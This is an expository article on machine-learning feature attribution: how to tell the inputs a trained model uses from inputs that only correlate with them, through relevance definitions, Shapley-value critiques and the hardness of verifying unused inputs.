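# Telling the inputs a model uses from the inputs that merely correlate with them

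## What is the difference between using an input and correlating with one?

Feature attribution methods in machine learning score how much each input of a trained model contributed to the model's result. The inputs, usually called features, are the separate values that go into the model, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, the pixels of a photograph, or the income on a loan application. Training fits the model to past cases with recorded correct answers. The correct answer, the real-world quantity the model is built to predict, is called the target, written Y. The value that the trained model returns for an input x is its output, written f(x). Target and output can differ even when the model is good, because the model calculates a borrower's risk of default from the application form, whereas the target is whether the borrower actually defaults.

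An attribution starts from the model f and one particular case x, and assigns a score to every input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the scores as a division of credit or blame for the prediction. Most of the methods it covers are additive, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between f(x) and the output at some reference input. If a model returns 0.7 for an applicant and 0.4 for the reference, the scores add up to 0.3. A score may reflect the data rather than the model, because an input can get credit either when the calculation depends on it or when it correlates with something else the calculation depends on, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

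### Two inputs that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the smallest example in which this happens. Two binary inputs, X1 and X2, are always equal. Both are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1.

The output of this model, f, does not depend on x2, since f(1, 0) = f(1, 1) = 1 and f(0, 0) = f(0, 1) = 0. Yet X2 alone predicts the output perfectly, and by any measure of association it is as close to the output as X1 is.

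The evidence for that last claim comes from (1, 0) and (0, 1), two combinations that never occur in the data. A log of the model's outputs on real cases would contain only (0, 0) with output 0 and (1, 1) with output 1, which fit f = x1, f = x2 and the average of the two inputs equally well. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes the same situation with a normally distributed X1 and an exact copy X2. The function f = x2 does not depend on x1. The function f = ½x1 + ½x2 depends on both, since moving from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1 with x2 unchanged. Yet the two functions return identical values on every case that can occur, so no number of recorded outputs on real cases can show which copy the model uses. Finding out requires inspecting the function itself or evaluating it on inputs that the data do not contain.

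### What counts as use

A model uses an input if changing that input, with the others fixed, changes the output somewhere in the input space. Raskutti and colleagues formally define the opposite condition. A function f does not depend on input j if there is some function g of the remaining inputs such that f(x) = g(x without its j-th entry) for every x. They measure dependence by the largest gap |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs x and x′ that differ only in input j. The model uses the input exactly when this gap is above zero. The definition doesn't involve probability, so the result for a given f doesn't depend on the dataset.

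A model can use an input even if changing that input has no effect at some points. For example, if f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, changing x1 does not change the output when x2 is 0, but the model still uses x1, because the output equals x1 when x2 is 1. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish between no dependence anywhere, no dependence in the neighbourhood of a given x, and a slope of zero at x. If the function is smooth enough, each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. So finding that the output is flat in income at one applicant's form does not show that the model never uses income.

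"Changing an input" here means feeding the program a different value, even if nothing outside the program changes. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) uses "variable" for the real-world quantity and "feature" for the corresponding model input. Typing a different zip code into a form changes only the feature, while moving house changes the variable and probably several others. Janzing and colleagues make the same distinction, treating a program's inputs as causes of its output regardless of what causes what in the world. For example, a disease may cause the symptoms a model uses to predict it, but within the model the symptoms cause the prediction.

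Under this definition, an attribution method should give a score of zero to any input the model does not use. Sarpong and Commey list this requirement among the standard axioms of the field. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call it Dummy in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and state it as follows: if changing input i never changes the output of f, whatever the other inputs are, then the score of input i is 0. Some widely used methods violate it, even though it seems obvious.

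### Correlation with the target and correlation with a used input

Correlation is a property of the data and can exist without f. Here it means any statistical dependence, so two quantities correlate if knowing one changes the probabilities of the other. The correlation coefficient measures only linear dependence. If X is standard normal and Y = X², the coefficient is zero even though X determines Y. Raskutti and colleagues use this example to argue against screening inputs by their correlation coefficients.

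An input can correlate with the target, and it can correlate with another input that the model uses. The two often occur together, which is why people confuse them, but neither requires the other. Suppose Y = X1 + X2, with X1 and X2 independent, and a model returns f = x1. Then X2 correlates with the target, but it does not correlate with X1 or with the model's output, and the model does not use it. An attribution that gave X2 credit for this model's output would be wrong, however well X2 predicts Y.

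In an example from König and colleagues, a model makes its prediction from zip code and job experience. The model does not use ethnicity, but ethnicity correlates with zip code and, through it, with the output. This holds whether or not ethnicity has any connection with the target. (Some inputs that correlate with a used input but not with the target, called suppressors, are even worth using.) A score based on use would be zero for ethnicity, so it would not show that information about ethnicity reaches the output through zip code. A score based on association would show this, but not which of the used inputs carries the information.

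An attribution method can credit a variable that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, so the model cannot use it. Because body mass index correlates with the inputs they kept, one version of the Shapley value, an attribution method from game theory, still gave it a share of the credit.

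The distinction sometimes matters legally. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a system that helps a moving company decide whom to hire. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the hiring decisions. If the system uses lifting ability, the company may have a defence of business necessity under American discrimination law, which it would not have if the system used gender. Correlation coefficients cannot separate the two possibilities, so an analyst experiments on the model. The classifier approves 20% of the women. When the analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the number approved stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability has more influence than gender on the approval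 of women.

Replacing the chosen input with random values breaks its link to all the other inputs, so any change in the approvals can only come from that input. A change is therefore good evidence that the model uses the input. Finding no change is weaker evidence that the model ignores it, because effects on individuals can cancel out in a total. Suppose a classifier approved women over forty and men under forty, and half of the women were over forty, so that it approved half of the women. With random gender entries it would still approve half of them, though not all the same women. An analyst who looked only at the total would miss that the model uses gender in every decision.

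Chen and colleagues argue that whether to measure use or correlation depends on the purpose. An applicant whom a bank has refused wants to know which entries on the form would change the decision, and entries the model doesn't use won't change it. A biologist who fits a model to gene expression data to decide which genes to test next cares little about that particular model. If two genes carry the same information and the model uses only one, the biologist still wants to know about both. An answer to the biologist's question can therefore mislead the applicant, because it may include inputs the model doesn't use.

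### Strong relevance, weak relevance and irrelevance

An input's correlation with the target can also depend on which other inputs are known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes an input's association with the target on its own from the association that remains once some set of other inputs is known, and gives examples to show that neither implies the other. The standard vocabulary for this distinction comes from *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) and the longer treatment in *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997). Both papers are about choosing which inputs to keep, because many learning algorithms of the time lost accuracy when they received more inputs than they needed.

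Write Si for the set of all inputs except Xi. The input Xi is strongly relevant if there are values xi, si and y, with p(Xi = xi, Si = si) > 0, such that

p(Y = y | Xi = xi, Si = si) ≠ p(Y = y | Si = si).

If adding Xi to all the other inputs changes the probabilities of the target for even one combination of values that can occur, Xi carries information about the target that the other inputs together do not.

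The input Xi is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but there is some subset S′i of the other inputs, and values xi, s′i and y with p(Xi = xi, S′i = s′i) > 0, such that

p(Y = y | Xi = xi, S′i = s′i) ≠ p(Y = y | S′i = s′i).

The comparison is the same, but with a smaller set of other inputs. If this subset is empty, the formula reduces to correlation between Xi and the target. An input that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant, meaning it adds no information about the target, whichever other inputs are already known.

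Suppose the target Y is the common value of the two inputs that are always equal. Once we know X2, we know Y, so learning X1 adds nothing. X1 is therefore not strongly relevant, and by symmetry neither is X2. But without conditioning on any other input, learning that X1 = 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from one half to one, and the same holds for X2. Both inputs are therefore weakly relevant, and the definitions treat them identically, even though the model f = x1 uses only X1. Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* points out that adding an exact copy of any strongly relevant input to a dataset makes both the original and the copy only weakly relevant. Whether an input is strongly relevant thus depends on which other inputs are in the dataset.

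A common way of preparing data has the same effect as exact copies. To feed a category such as colour into a neural network, practitioners often give each possible colour its own 0/1 input, exactly one of which is 1. With four colours, any three of these inputs determine the fourth, so none of them can be strongly relevant, even if the target depends only on colour.

The word "irrelevant" has two meanings in these papers. Janzing and colleagues call X2 "irrelevant" in their example because f does not depend on it, and Chen and colleagues use the word in the same way. By John and colleagues' definitions, however, X2 is weakly relevant when the target equals the common value. From here on, "irrelevant" has only John and colleagues' meaning, and "not used" describes an input that the function does not depend on.

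### Why two degrees: Correlated XOR

John and colleagues argued for two degrees of relevance with an example they named Correlated XOR. Of its five binary inputs, X1, X2 and X3 vary freely, X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. The eight possible cases are equally likely. The target is Y = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they agree.

| X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | Y |
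|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X1 is strongly relevant because knowing it changes the probability that Y = 1 even when the other four inputs are known. For example, two rows of the table have X2 = 0, X3 = 0, X4 = 1 and X5 = 1, one with Y = 0 and one with Y = 1, so the probability that Y = 1 given those four values is one half. If X1 = 1 is also known, the probability is one.

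X2 is not strongly relevant, because the other four inputs include X4, which determines X2, so X2 adds nothing once they are known. But X2 is weakly relevant, because it adds information to the subset that contains X1 alone. The probability that Y = 1 is one half given X1 = 1, and one given X1 = 1 and X2 = 0. The same steps with X4 = 1 in place of X2 = 0 show that X4 is weakly relevant too. The choice of subset matters, because X2 adds nothing to the empty set, where Y is 1 in half of the rows whether X2 is 0 or 1, and nothing to the subset that contains X1 and X4.

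X3 and X5 are related only to each other. Both are irrelevant because learning either one doesn't change the probabilities of Y, whichever other inputs are already known.

This is the desired division, since predicting Y requires X1 and either X2 or X4, but not X3 or X5. John and colleagues showed that earlier single-degree definitions could not produce it. One counted an input as relevant if it appeared in every Boolean formula for the target. Only X1 qualifies, because the target can also be written as X1 XOR (not X4), which omits X2. Another required the input to change the probabilities of Y by itself, which makes no input relevant. A third required it to change the joint probabilities of Y and the remaining inputs. That makes all five relevant, even X3, because X5 can be inferred from it. Strong relevance alone also selects only X1. All four criteria classify X2, X3, X4 and X5 the same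 way, so none of them separates an input that has a substitute from a worthless one.

Correlated XOR also shows the difference between correlating with an input the model uses and correlating with the target. X4 is perfectly negatively correlated with X2, which a model computing X1 XOR X2 uses, but X4 on its own is independent of the target. Even X1, the one strongly relevant input, is independent of the target on its own. Turney calls such inputs contextual, in contrast to primary inputs, which are informative on their own. In recognising spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary and the speaker's accent is contextual, because the accent helps only in combination with the sound. A contextual input may be either strongly or weakly relevant.

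### The best possible predictor and a trained model

These formulas contain the target, the inputs and their joint probability distribution, but no trained model. Replacing Y with f(X) would make the definitions describe a model's output, but John and colleagues wrote them for the target. Kohavi and John explicitly tied relevance to the optimal Bayes classifier, an ideal predictor that uses the full distribution to always predict the most probable answer. They call an input strongly relevant if removing it alone makes this predictor perform worse.

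That paraphrase does not quite match the formula. For example, suppose a model has a single binary input X, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and the target is 1 in 90% of cases when X = 1 and in 70% when X = 0. Learning X changes the probabilities, so X is strongly relevant by the formula. But the best guess is always 1, with or without X, and it is right 80% of the time. Removing X therefore loses information about the target but does not reduce accuracy. The definitions here follow the formula because it is the safer guide.

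A trained model can need an input that is irrelevant under the formula, even though an ideal predictor would not. Kohavi and John showed this with a perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and returns 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. In their limited version, the threshold is fixed at zero. An input that always equals 1 is irrelevant by definition, because it never varies and so cannot change any probability. But this perceptron needs that input if its task is to return 1 exactly when some positive measurement x is greater than 3. Without the constant input, the sum is w·x, which has the same sign for every positive x, so the classifier always gives the same answer. With the constant, weights of 1 and −3 produce the sum x − 3, and the classifier is perfect. The model also uses the constant in the exact sense above, since changing it to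 0 at x = 2 raises the sum from −1 to 2 and flips the output.

In 1994 John and colleagues wrote that irrelevant inputs "can never contribute to prediction accuracy". This is true of the ideal predictor but not of the limited perceptron. Kohavi and John thought such cases were rare, and an ordinary perceptron doesn't need the constant because it can adjust its threshold. Their second example shows that the best model of a given kind can also leave strongly relevant inputs unused. Three binary inputs vary freely, and the target is (X1 AND X2) OR X3, so all three are strongly relevant. If the model can only be a single chain of ANDs, the best one is X3 by itself. It is right in seven of the eight cases, and adding X1 or X2 makes it worse.

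It is more common for a trained model to use irrelevant inputs to no benefit. Kohavi and John ran C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on an artificial problem called Monk1, which has three relevant and three irrelevant inputs. The resulting tree had 15 internal nodes, each testing one input, and five of them tested irrelevant inputs. The tree misclassified 24.3% of cases. When C4.5 received only the three relevant inputs, the error fell to 11.1%. In an example from the 1994 paper, four inputs A0, A1, B0 and B1 determine the target as (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1), and a fifth input matches the target 75% of the time. The fifth input adds nothing given the other four, so it is only weakly relevant. The tree-learning program ID3 still put it at the root, so every prediction starts by testing it. Further down one branch, the tree also tested a sixth input that was random noise.

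## Do these definitions pick out the inputs a trained network uses?

John and colleagues defined relevance to the target, but a trained model need not depend on the same inputs as the target. The decision tree that ID3 built starts with an input that adds nothing to the others, and the best single chain of ANDs leaves out two strongly relevant inputs. To describe the model, we have to replace the target Y in the definitions with the model's output f(X). This simplifies the formulas, because the inputs completely determine f(X).

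### Relevance to the output

With Si again standing for all the inputs except Xi, the input Xi is strongly relevant to the output if there are values xi, si and y, with p(Xi = xi, Si = si) > 0, such that

p(f(X) = y | Xi = xi, Si = si) ≠ p(f(X) = y | Si = si).

The condition on the left fixes every input, so that probability is 1 if f returns y at this point and 0 if it doesn't. On the right Xi can still vary. The two sides differ only if Xi has a second possible value, one that also occurs together with si, at which f returns something else. So Xi is strongly relevant to the output exactly when the data support contains two points that agree on all the other inputs and have different outputs. (For continuous inputs, where each single point has probability zero, sets of points with positive probability take the place of the two points.)

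The definition of use also requires two such points, but it allows them to lie anywhere in the input space. Strong relevance to the output therefore implies use. Use does not imply strong relevance when the two inputs are always equal. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) can occur, and they differ in both inputs, so neither input is strongly relevant to the output of any function. For f = x1, both inputs are weakly relevant to the output, as they were to the target, so the relevance definitions do not distinguish the used input from the unused one.

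The function f = x1 − x2 is a more extreme case. It uses both inputs, since f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) = −1. But if the inputs are always equal, the output is always 0. Knowing the inputs then doesn't change the output's probabilities, so both inputs are irrelevant to the output.

| Label with respect to the output | Example of a used input | Example of an unused input |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly relevant | X1 in f = x1, inputs independent | None exists |
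| Weakly relevant | X1 in f = x1, inputs always equal | X2 in f = x1, inputs always equal |
| Irrelevant | X1 in f = x1 − x2, inputs always equal | X2 in f = x1, inputs independent |

If an input is strongly relevant to the output, the network must use it, but the other two labels don't determine whether an input is used. No other label of the same kind would do better, because these definitions depend on f only through its values on the data support. Two functions that agree there, such as f = x1 and f = x2 here, must therefore give each input the same label.

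### When nearly every input is strongly relevant

If every combination of input values can occur, an input is strongly relevant to the output exactly when the model uses it. The label is then correct but not very helpful for a neural network, because a dense network multiplies every input by weights, and training rarely leaves all of an input's weights at exactly zero. For example, in f = x1 + 0.000001·x2 with independent inputs, X2 is strongly relevant even though it changes only the sixth decimal of the output.

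In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) object to applying standard tests of conditional independence to models. Such a test starts from the hypothesis that an input and some result are independent once the other inputs are known. They argue that this hypothesis is always false when the result is the output of a dense network, because any change to the input changes the output numerically, so the test would count every input as important. "Always" is slightly too strong. The argument requires that the input can still vary when the others are fixed, and an exact copy of another input can't. Many networks also set negative intermediate values to zero, which can hide a small change, and a model that returns only a class label hides most small changes. The objection does hold for a network with a numerical output and freely varying inputs,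 and it calls for a measure of how much the network uses each input.

### How much the other inputs leave open

The natural graded version of strong relevance is

E[Var(f(X) | Si)].

The calculation holds the other inputs at values that occur in the data, lets Xi vary as it does in the data when the others have those values, and takes the variance of the output. It then averages this variance over all the settings of the other inputs. The result is zero exactly when the other inputs determine the output, meaning Xi is not strongly relevant to it. It also equals the mean squared error of the best prediction of the output from the other inputs. In the example with the tiny weight, if X1 and X2 each have variance 1, X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0.000000000001.

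That solves the problem of tiny effects but not the problem of copies. Suppose the model is f = x1 and its two inputs are standard normal with correlation r. Given X2, the variance of X1 is 1 − r², so X1 scores 1 − r². Given X1, the output is fixed, so X2 scores 0. As r approaches 1, the score of X1 falls towards 0, even though X1 is the only input the model uses.

| Correlation r | Score of X1 (used) | Score of X2 (not used) | Share of the output's variance that X2 alone explains |
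|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The function is the same in every row. At r = 0.99 the measure still ranks the two inputs correctly, but the only input the model uses scores 0.0199 out of a possible 1. A score this low can rank an input below others that the model weights less. For example, if the model is f = x1 + 0.2·x3, where X3 is a third standard normal input independent of the first two, then at r = 0.99 X3 scores 0.04, about twice as much as X1, although its weight is a fifth as large.

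Estimation error can also easily hide small true scores, as Raskutti and colleagues found in a simulation. They generated data with 18 inputs, 12 of them pure noise. In one version, the other six formed three pairs of near-copies, and the function that generated the target contained both members of each pair. One method they tried, LOCO (leave one covariate out), measures how much a model's prediction error rises without a given input. With squared error and a sufficiently flexible model, that rise estimates E[Var(f(X) | Si)] for the generating function, because noise in the target adds the same amount to the error with the input and the error without it. With 500 cases, removing one member of a pair barely raised the error, and the six inputs in the function scored about as low as the 12 noise inputs. An analyst with real data must also estimate how each input varies given all the others.

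In photographs, a pixel's neighbours usually predict its value well. Suppose they account for 98% of its variance, and the output changes in proportion to the pixel with weight w. The pixel's score is then w² times the remaining 2% of its variance. Two pixels with the same weight and variance can score very differently if one lies in a smooth patch of sky and the other in rough grass, where neighbours are worse predictors. A heat map of this measure would therefore partly show how predictable each pixel is. A corner pixel that is black in every image scores zero whatever its weight.

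The failure is complete when a category is coded as several 0/1 inputs. With four colours, any three of the inputs determine the fourth, so all four score exactly zero for every network, even one whose output depends only on colour. The data also don't determine which of the four inputs a network uses. One network might return the input for red, and another might return 1 minus the sum of the inputs for blue, green and yellow. Their outputs match for every object that has exactly one colour, but the first network uses one input and the second uses the other three.

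Scoring the four inputs as a group avoids the zero, since the other inputs in the dataset no longer reveal the colour. Similarly, X1 and X2 in the correlated example together score 1, the full variance of the output, although their separate scores add up to 0.0199. Burns and colleagues also test sets of inputs, such as a region of an image. But a group score doesn't show which members of the group the model uses. That hardly matters for colour, because nobody cares which of the four codes the network uses, but it may be exactly what we want to know about two correlated medical measurements, or about gender and lifting ability.

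### Other notions of zero importance

Strong relevance and use are two of several standards for deciding whether an input has no importance. Raskutti and colleagues collect these standards under the name null importance. Their idea is that every method of scoring inputs should come with a statement of what a score of zero means. Their definitions concern an input Xj and a quantity Y, which may be the target or a model's output.

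| Notion | Xj has zero importance if |
|---|---|
| Functional, global | f does not depend on xj anywhere |
| Functional, local | f does not depend on xj in some neighbourhood of a given x |
| Functional, pointwise | the slope of f in the direction of xj is zero at a given x |
| Marginal | Xj and Y are independent |
| Conditional | Xj and Y are independent once all the other inputs are known |
| Risk-based | the best model without Xj predicts Y as well as the best model with it |
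| Causal | setting Xj to different values from outside does not change the distribution of Y |

The global functional notion is the exact opposite of use, and the conditional notion is the opposite of strong relevance. No row of the table corresponds to weak relevance. In Correlated XOR, both X2 and the worthless X3 have zero importance by the marginal and conditional standards. X2's contribution shows up only when it is tested with some, but not all, of the other inputs.

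The functional and conditional notions coincide if Y equals f(X) exactly, f is smooth enough, Xj still varies when the other inputs are fixed, and its density is positive at nearly all the values it can then take. The proof also needs those values to form an unbroken interval, since a function can be flat on two separate intervals but have a different height on each. If Y is a model's output, the first condition holds automatically, and for an ordinary network so does the second. The inputs must still not be redundant, a requirement that copies, neighbouring pixels and colour codes violate or nearly violate. Even when all the conditions hold, the result covers only the data support, so an input that affects f only at points that never occur counts as having no importance.

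Risk-based importance depends on the class of models allowed. It agrees with the conditional notion if that class is rich enough and the loss is minimized only by predicting the whole distribution of Y correctly. Squared error is minimized by predicting just the mean correctly, so it gives zero importance to an input that affects the spread of Y but not its mean. This difference disappears when Y is a model's output, because the inputs together determine the output exactly.

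Raskutti and colleagues show with a counterexample that conditional importance and the risk-based standard can disagree when the class of models is too limited. X1 is uniform between −1 and 1, X2 is its square, and the target equals X2. Since X1 determines X2, the conditional importance of X2 is zero. But suppose only linear models are allowed. With both inputs, the model f = x2 predicts the target exactly. Without X2, the best linear model is the constant 1/3, with a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.09. X2 is therefore important by the risk-based standard, because a linear model can't square X1.

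The marginal and causal notions coincide if an experimenter assigns the values of Xj at random. Without randomization, they can differ in either direction. If Xj is independent of the other inputs, zero conditional importance implies zero marginal importance. The reverse does not hold, since X1 in Correlated XOR has zero marginal importance but nonzero conditional importance. A program can also use an input that has zero causal importance. If Y is the XOR of two fair coin tosses, setting the first toss to 0 or 1 leaves Y a fair coin toss, so the first input has zero causal importance, although a program that calculates the XOR uses it every time.

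The choice of definition affects audits. Raskutti and colleagues treat the search for proxies of a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, as a question of conditional importance, where an input is a proxy if it carries information about the attribute that the other inputs don't. If a dataset contains both zip codes and district names, and each determines the other, neither counts as a proxy, even if either one alone reveals a person's ethnicity almost perfectly. Strong relevance has the same problem with copied inputs.

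### Minimal sets of values that fix a prediction

The functional notions involve no probabilities. Neither does a definition from formal explainability, a line of research that uses logic to derive statements about a classifier that hold without exception. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, start from one particular input v and its prediction f(v). A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their values in v guarantees the prediction:

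for every x in the input space, if xi = vi for all i in the set, then f(x) = f(v).

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its members makes it insufficient. Marques-Silva and Huang call an input relevant to the prediction if at least one minimal sufficient set contains it. Because "relevant" already has another meaning here, we call such inputs "logically relevant".

Their main example has four binary inputs. The output is 1 if x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and fixing x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees that output whatever x1 is. Freeing any of the three breaks the guarantee. If x4 is free, for instance, the output is 1 at (0, 0, 0, 1). So every sufficient set contains x2, x3 and x4, the only minimal set is {x2, x3, x4}, and x1 is not logically relevant to this prediction. The result is different at other points of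 the same function.

| v | f(v) | Minimal sufficient sets | Logically relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | {x2, x3, x4} | x2, x3, x4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | {x1, x2, x3, x4} | all four |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | {x1} and {x2, x3, x4} | all four |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | {x1} and {x2, x3} | x1, x2, x3 |

In the last row, changing x1 alone leaves the output at 0 because two of the other inputs are 1. But x1 is still logically relevant, since its value by itself guarantees the output. The definition therefore covers cases of overlapping causes that changing one input at a time would miss.

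A model uses an input exactly when the input is logically relevant to the prediction for at least one point in the input space. If f uses input i, there are two points that differ only in i and have different outputs. At the first of these points, fixing all the other inputs does not guarantee the output, so every sufficient set must contain i. Conversely, suppose some minimal sufficient set at v contains i. Without i the set is no longer sufficient, so there is a point x that agrees with v on the rest of the set but has a different output. Changing input i of x to its value in v restores the output f(v), so f uses i. Of the definitions that apply to single predictions, logical relevance is the one that fits the definition of use without further assumptions.

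### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang use logical relevance to criticize Shapley values. In their version, an input's Shapley value is the average change in the mean output when that input is fixed at its value in v, taken over all orders of fixing the inputs. Inputs not yet fixed are equally likely to take any of their possible values.

At (0, 0, 0, 0), fixing x1 at 0 raises the mean output from 3/16 to 3/8 if x1 comes first, and from 1/4 to 1/2 if it comes second or third. If x1 comes last, the output is already 0 and nothing changes. Each position is equally likely, so the value for x1 is a quarter of 3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0, which is 0.172. The other three inputs get −0.120 each, so x1 has the largest score in absolute terms even though it is the one input that is not logically relevant.

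Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common such cases are by going through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, a logically irrelevant input outranked a logically relevant one for at least one prediction. In 1.9%, a logically irrelevant input ranked first for at least one prediction, as in the example. The percentages are lower when taken over individual predictions, of which each function has 16. By their counts, misranking occurred in about 10% of predictions, and a logically irrelevant input ranked first in about 0.16%.

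*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) addresses the objection that Boolean functions are a special case. It reports misrankings in 151 of the 768 possible cases (19.7%) for a published decision tree based on symptoms such as vomiting and neck stiffness, and in 82 of 486 cases for another published tree, which separates ripe from unripe fruit. On five other datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

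Some of the constructed counterexamples are less convincing. In one, the output is 1 whenever x1 = 1, and 0, 2, 5 or 8 otherwise. At a point with x1 = 1, only x1 is logically relevant, but its Shapley value is 0 while the other two inputs get non-zero values. This result depends on averaging the labels 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8 as if they were quantities. If they are only names of classes, it makes more sense to explain whether the model predicts class 1. The function to explain then returns 1 when x1 = 1 and 0 otherwise, and x1 gets a Shapley value of 1/2 while the others get 0. The Boolean example still holds when its labels are treated as names, because swapping the two classes only reverses the signs of the Shapley values.

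One defence of Shapley values appeals to the sign of the score. In the Boolean example, x1 has a positive score and the other inputs have negative ones, so x1 appears to count against the prediction of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because x1 plays no part in changing the prediction either. Another defence is that Shapley values and logical relevance are different measures, so disagreement between them proves nothing. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that the smallest sets of changes that flip a prediction never include a logically irrelevant input, and that every logically relevant input appears in some prediction-flipping set from which nothing can be left out. At (0, 0, 0, 0), changing any one of x2, x3 and x4 is enough to flip the prediction, and x1 never has to change. They also answer the complaint that their notion of relevance is arbitrary by pointing out that research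 on logical abduction has used it since the 1990s.

The reply is strong if the score is meant to show which entries could change the decision. It is weaker if the user wants to know how the prediction departs from the average. The value x1 = 0 matters for that purpose, because the output could never have been 1 with x1 = 1. The example also doesn't show credit going to an unused input, because the function uses x1. Under the uniform distribution in these calculations, an unused input always scores zero. The opposite error in the same count matters more for telling whether a model uses an input. In 43,008 predictions, about 4% of the total, a logically relevant input had a Shapley value of exactly zero because its positive and negative contributions cancelled. A score of zero at one prediction therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the input.

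### The cost of checking

Marques-Silva and Huang get their results from complete tables, which list the function's output for every combination of inputs. The number of rows doubles with each binary input, so 30 inputs require more than a billion rows. For larger models, researchers use automated solvers, so it matters how much computation a solver may need in the worst case.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines how hard it is to tell whether a model uses an input, for several kinds of model whose output is a weighted sum of separate functions, one for each input. In a neural additive model, each of these functions is a small neural network. The paper calls an input redundant if changing it never changes the output, which is what "not used" means here. Deciding whether an input of a neural additive model is redundant is coNP-complete. Two points that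 differ only in one input and have different outputs prove that the model uses that input, and anyone can check this by running the model twice. But no known method can confirm in every case that no such pair exists, within a time that grows only moderately with the size of the model.

Checking whether a given set is sufficient can be easier. Bassan and colleagues give an efficient method for neural additive models when each input has a short fixed list of possible values, but they show that the task is coNP-hard for continuous inputs and for whole numbers from a large range. They describe explaining ordinary neural networks as at least NP-hard. An additive model is a neural network with most of its connections missing, so proving that an input is unused is also hard for neural networks in general. These results concern the worst case, and some networks are easy to check. For example, if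 all the weights that leave an input are zero, the first layer is enough to show that the network doesn't use that input.

An alternative that takes less computation is to examine one prediction and one input at a time. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, move one input through its whole range while holding the others at their values for that prediction. Their score is the share of the range in which the network's output leaves an interval around the predicted class. They use interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers instead of single ones, so the boundaries they find are guaranteed up to a chosen resolution. They vary only one input at a time because an earlier version, which searched the entire input space, required too much computation at around ten inputs.

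For one iris flower and a network with two hidden units, petal length scored 0.695, sepal length 0.249, petal width 0.210 and sepal width 0. Adam and Likas call high scores strong relevance and low ones weak relevance, but these meanings are unrelated to the ones John and colleagues give the same terms. A positive score proves that the network uses the input, since some change to that input alone moved the output. The zero for sepal width shows only that no change to it would have moved this flower out of the interval, and the network may still use sepal width for other flowers.

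### Leaving out impossible inputs

Logical relevance agrees with use because its definition covers "every x in the input space", including points that can never occur. An analyst might prefer a guarantee that covers only possible inputs, since no applicant has two ages. But under this restriction, inputs the network doesn't use can again count as relevant. Take the two equal inputs and f = x1. At (1, 1), fixing x1 at 1 guarantees the output with or without the restriction. Among possible inputs, fixing x2 at 1 also forces x1 to be 1, so {x2} becomes a second minimal set. Both inputs are now logically relevant, just as both are weakly relevant. Similarly, suppose each object has exactly one of four colours and a network returns the input for red. At a red object, the only minimal set without the restriction is {red = 1}, but with it {blue = 0, green = 0, yellow = 0} is another.

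The restriction to possible inputs can also remove an input that the model uses. Suppose f = x1 AND x2, and x1 is never 1 unless x2 is 1. At (1, 1), guaranteeing the output 1 across all inputs requires fixing both x1 and x2. Across only the possible inputs, fixing x1 at 1 is enough, so x2 is removed. It remains logically relevant only at (0, 0), where fixing x2 at 0 is enough to guarantee the output 0.

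If f = x1 − x2 and the two inputs are always equal, the output is 0 at every possible point. No input value needs to be fixed to guarantee that output, so neither input is logically relevant to any prediction.

Unlike exact copies, two normal inputs with r = 0.99 can in principle take any combination of values, so the restriction excludes nothing. The only minimal set for f = x1 is {x1}, for any r below 1. Logical relevance therefore gives a clear answer, while the graded measure gives 0.0199. But that answer depends on points such as (3, −3), where the inputs differ by 6. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14, so this is a gap of about 42 standard deviations, and no dataset will ever contain such a point.

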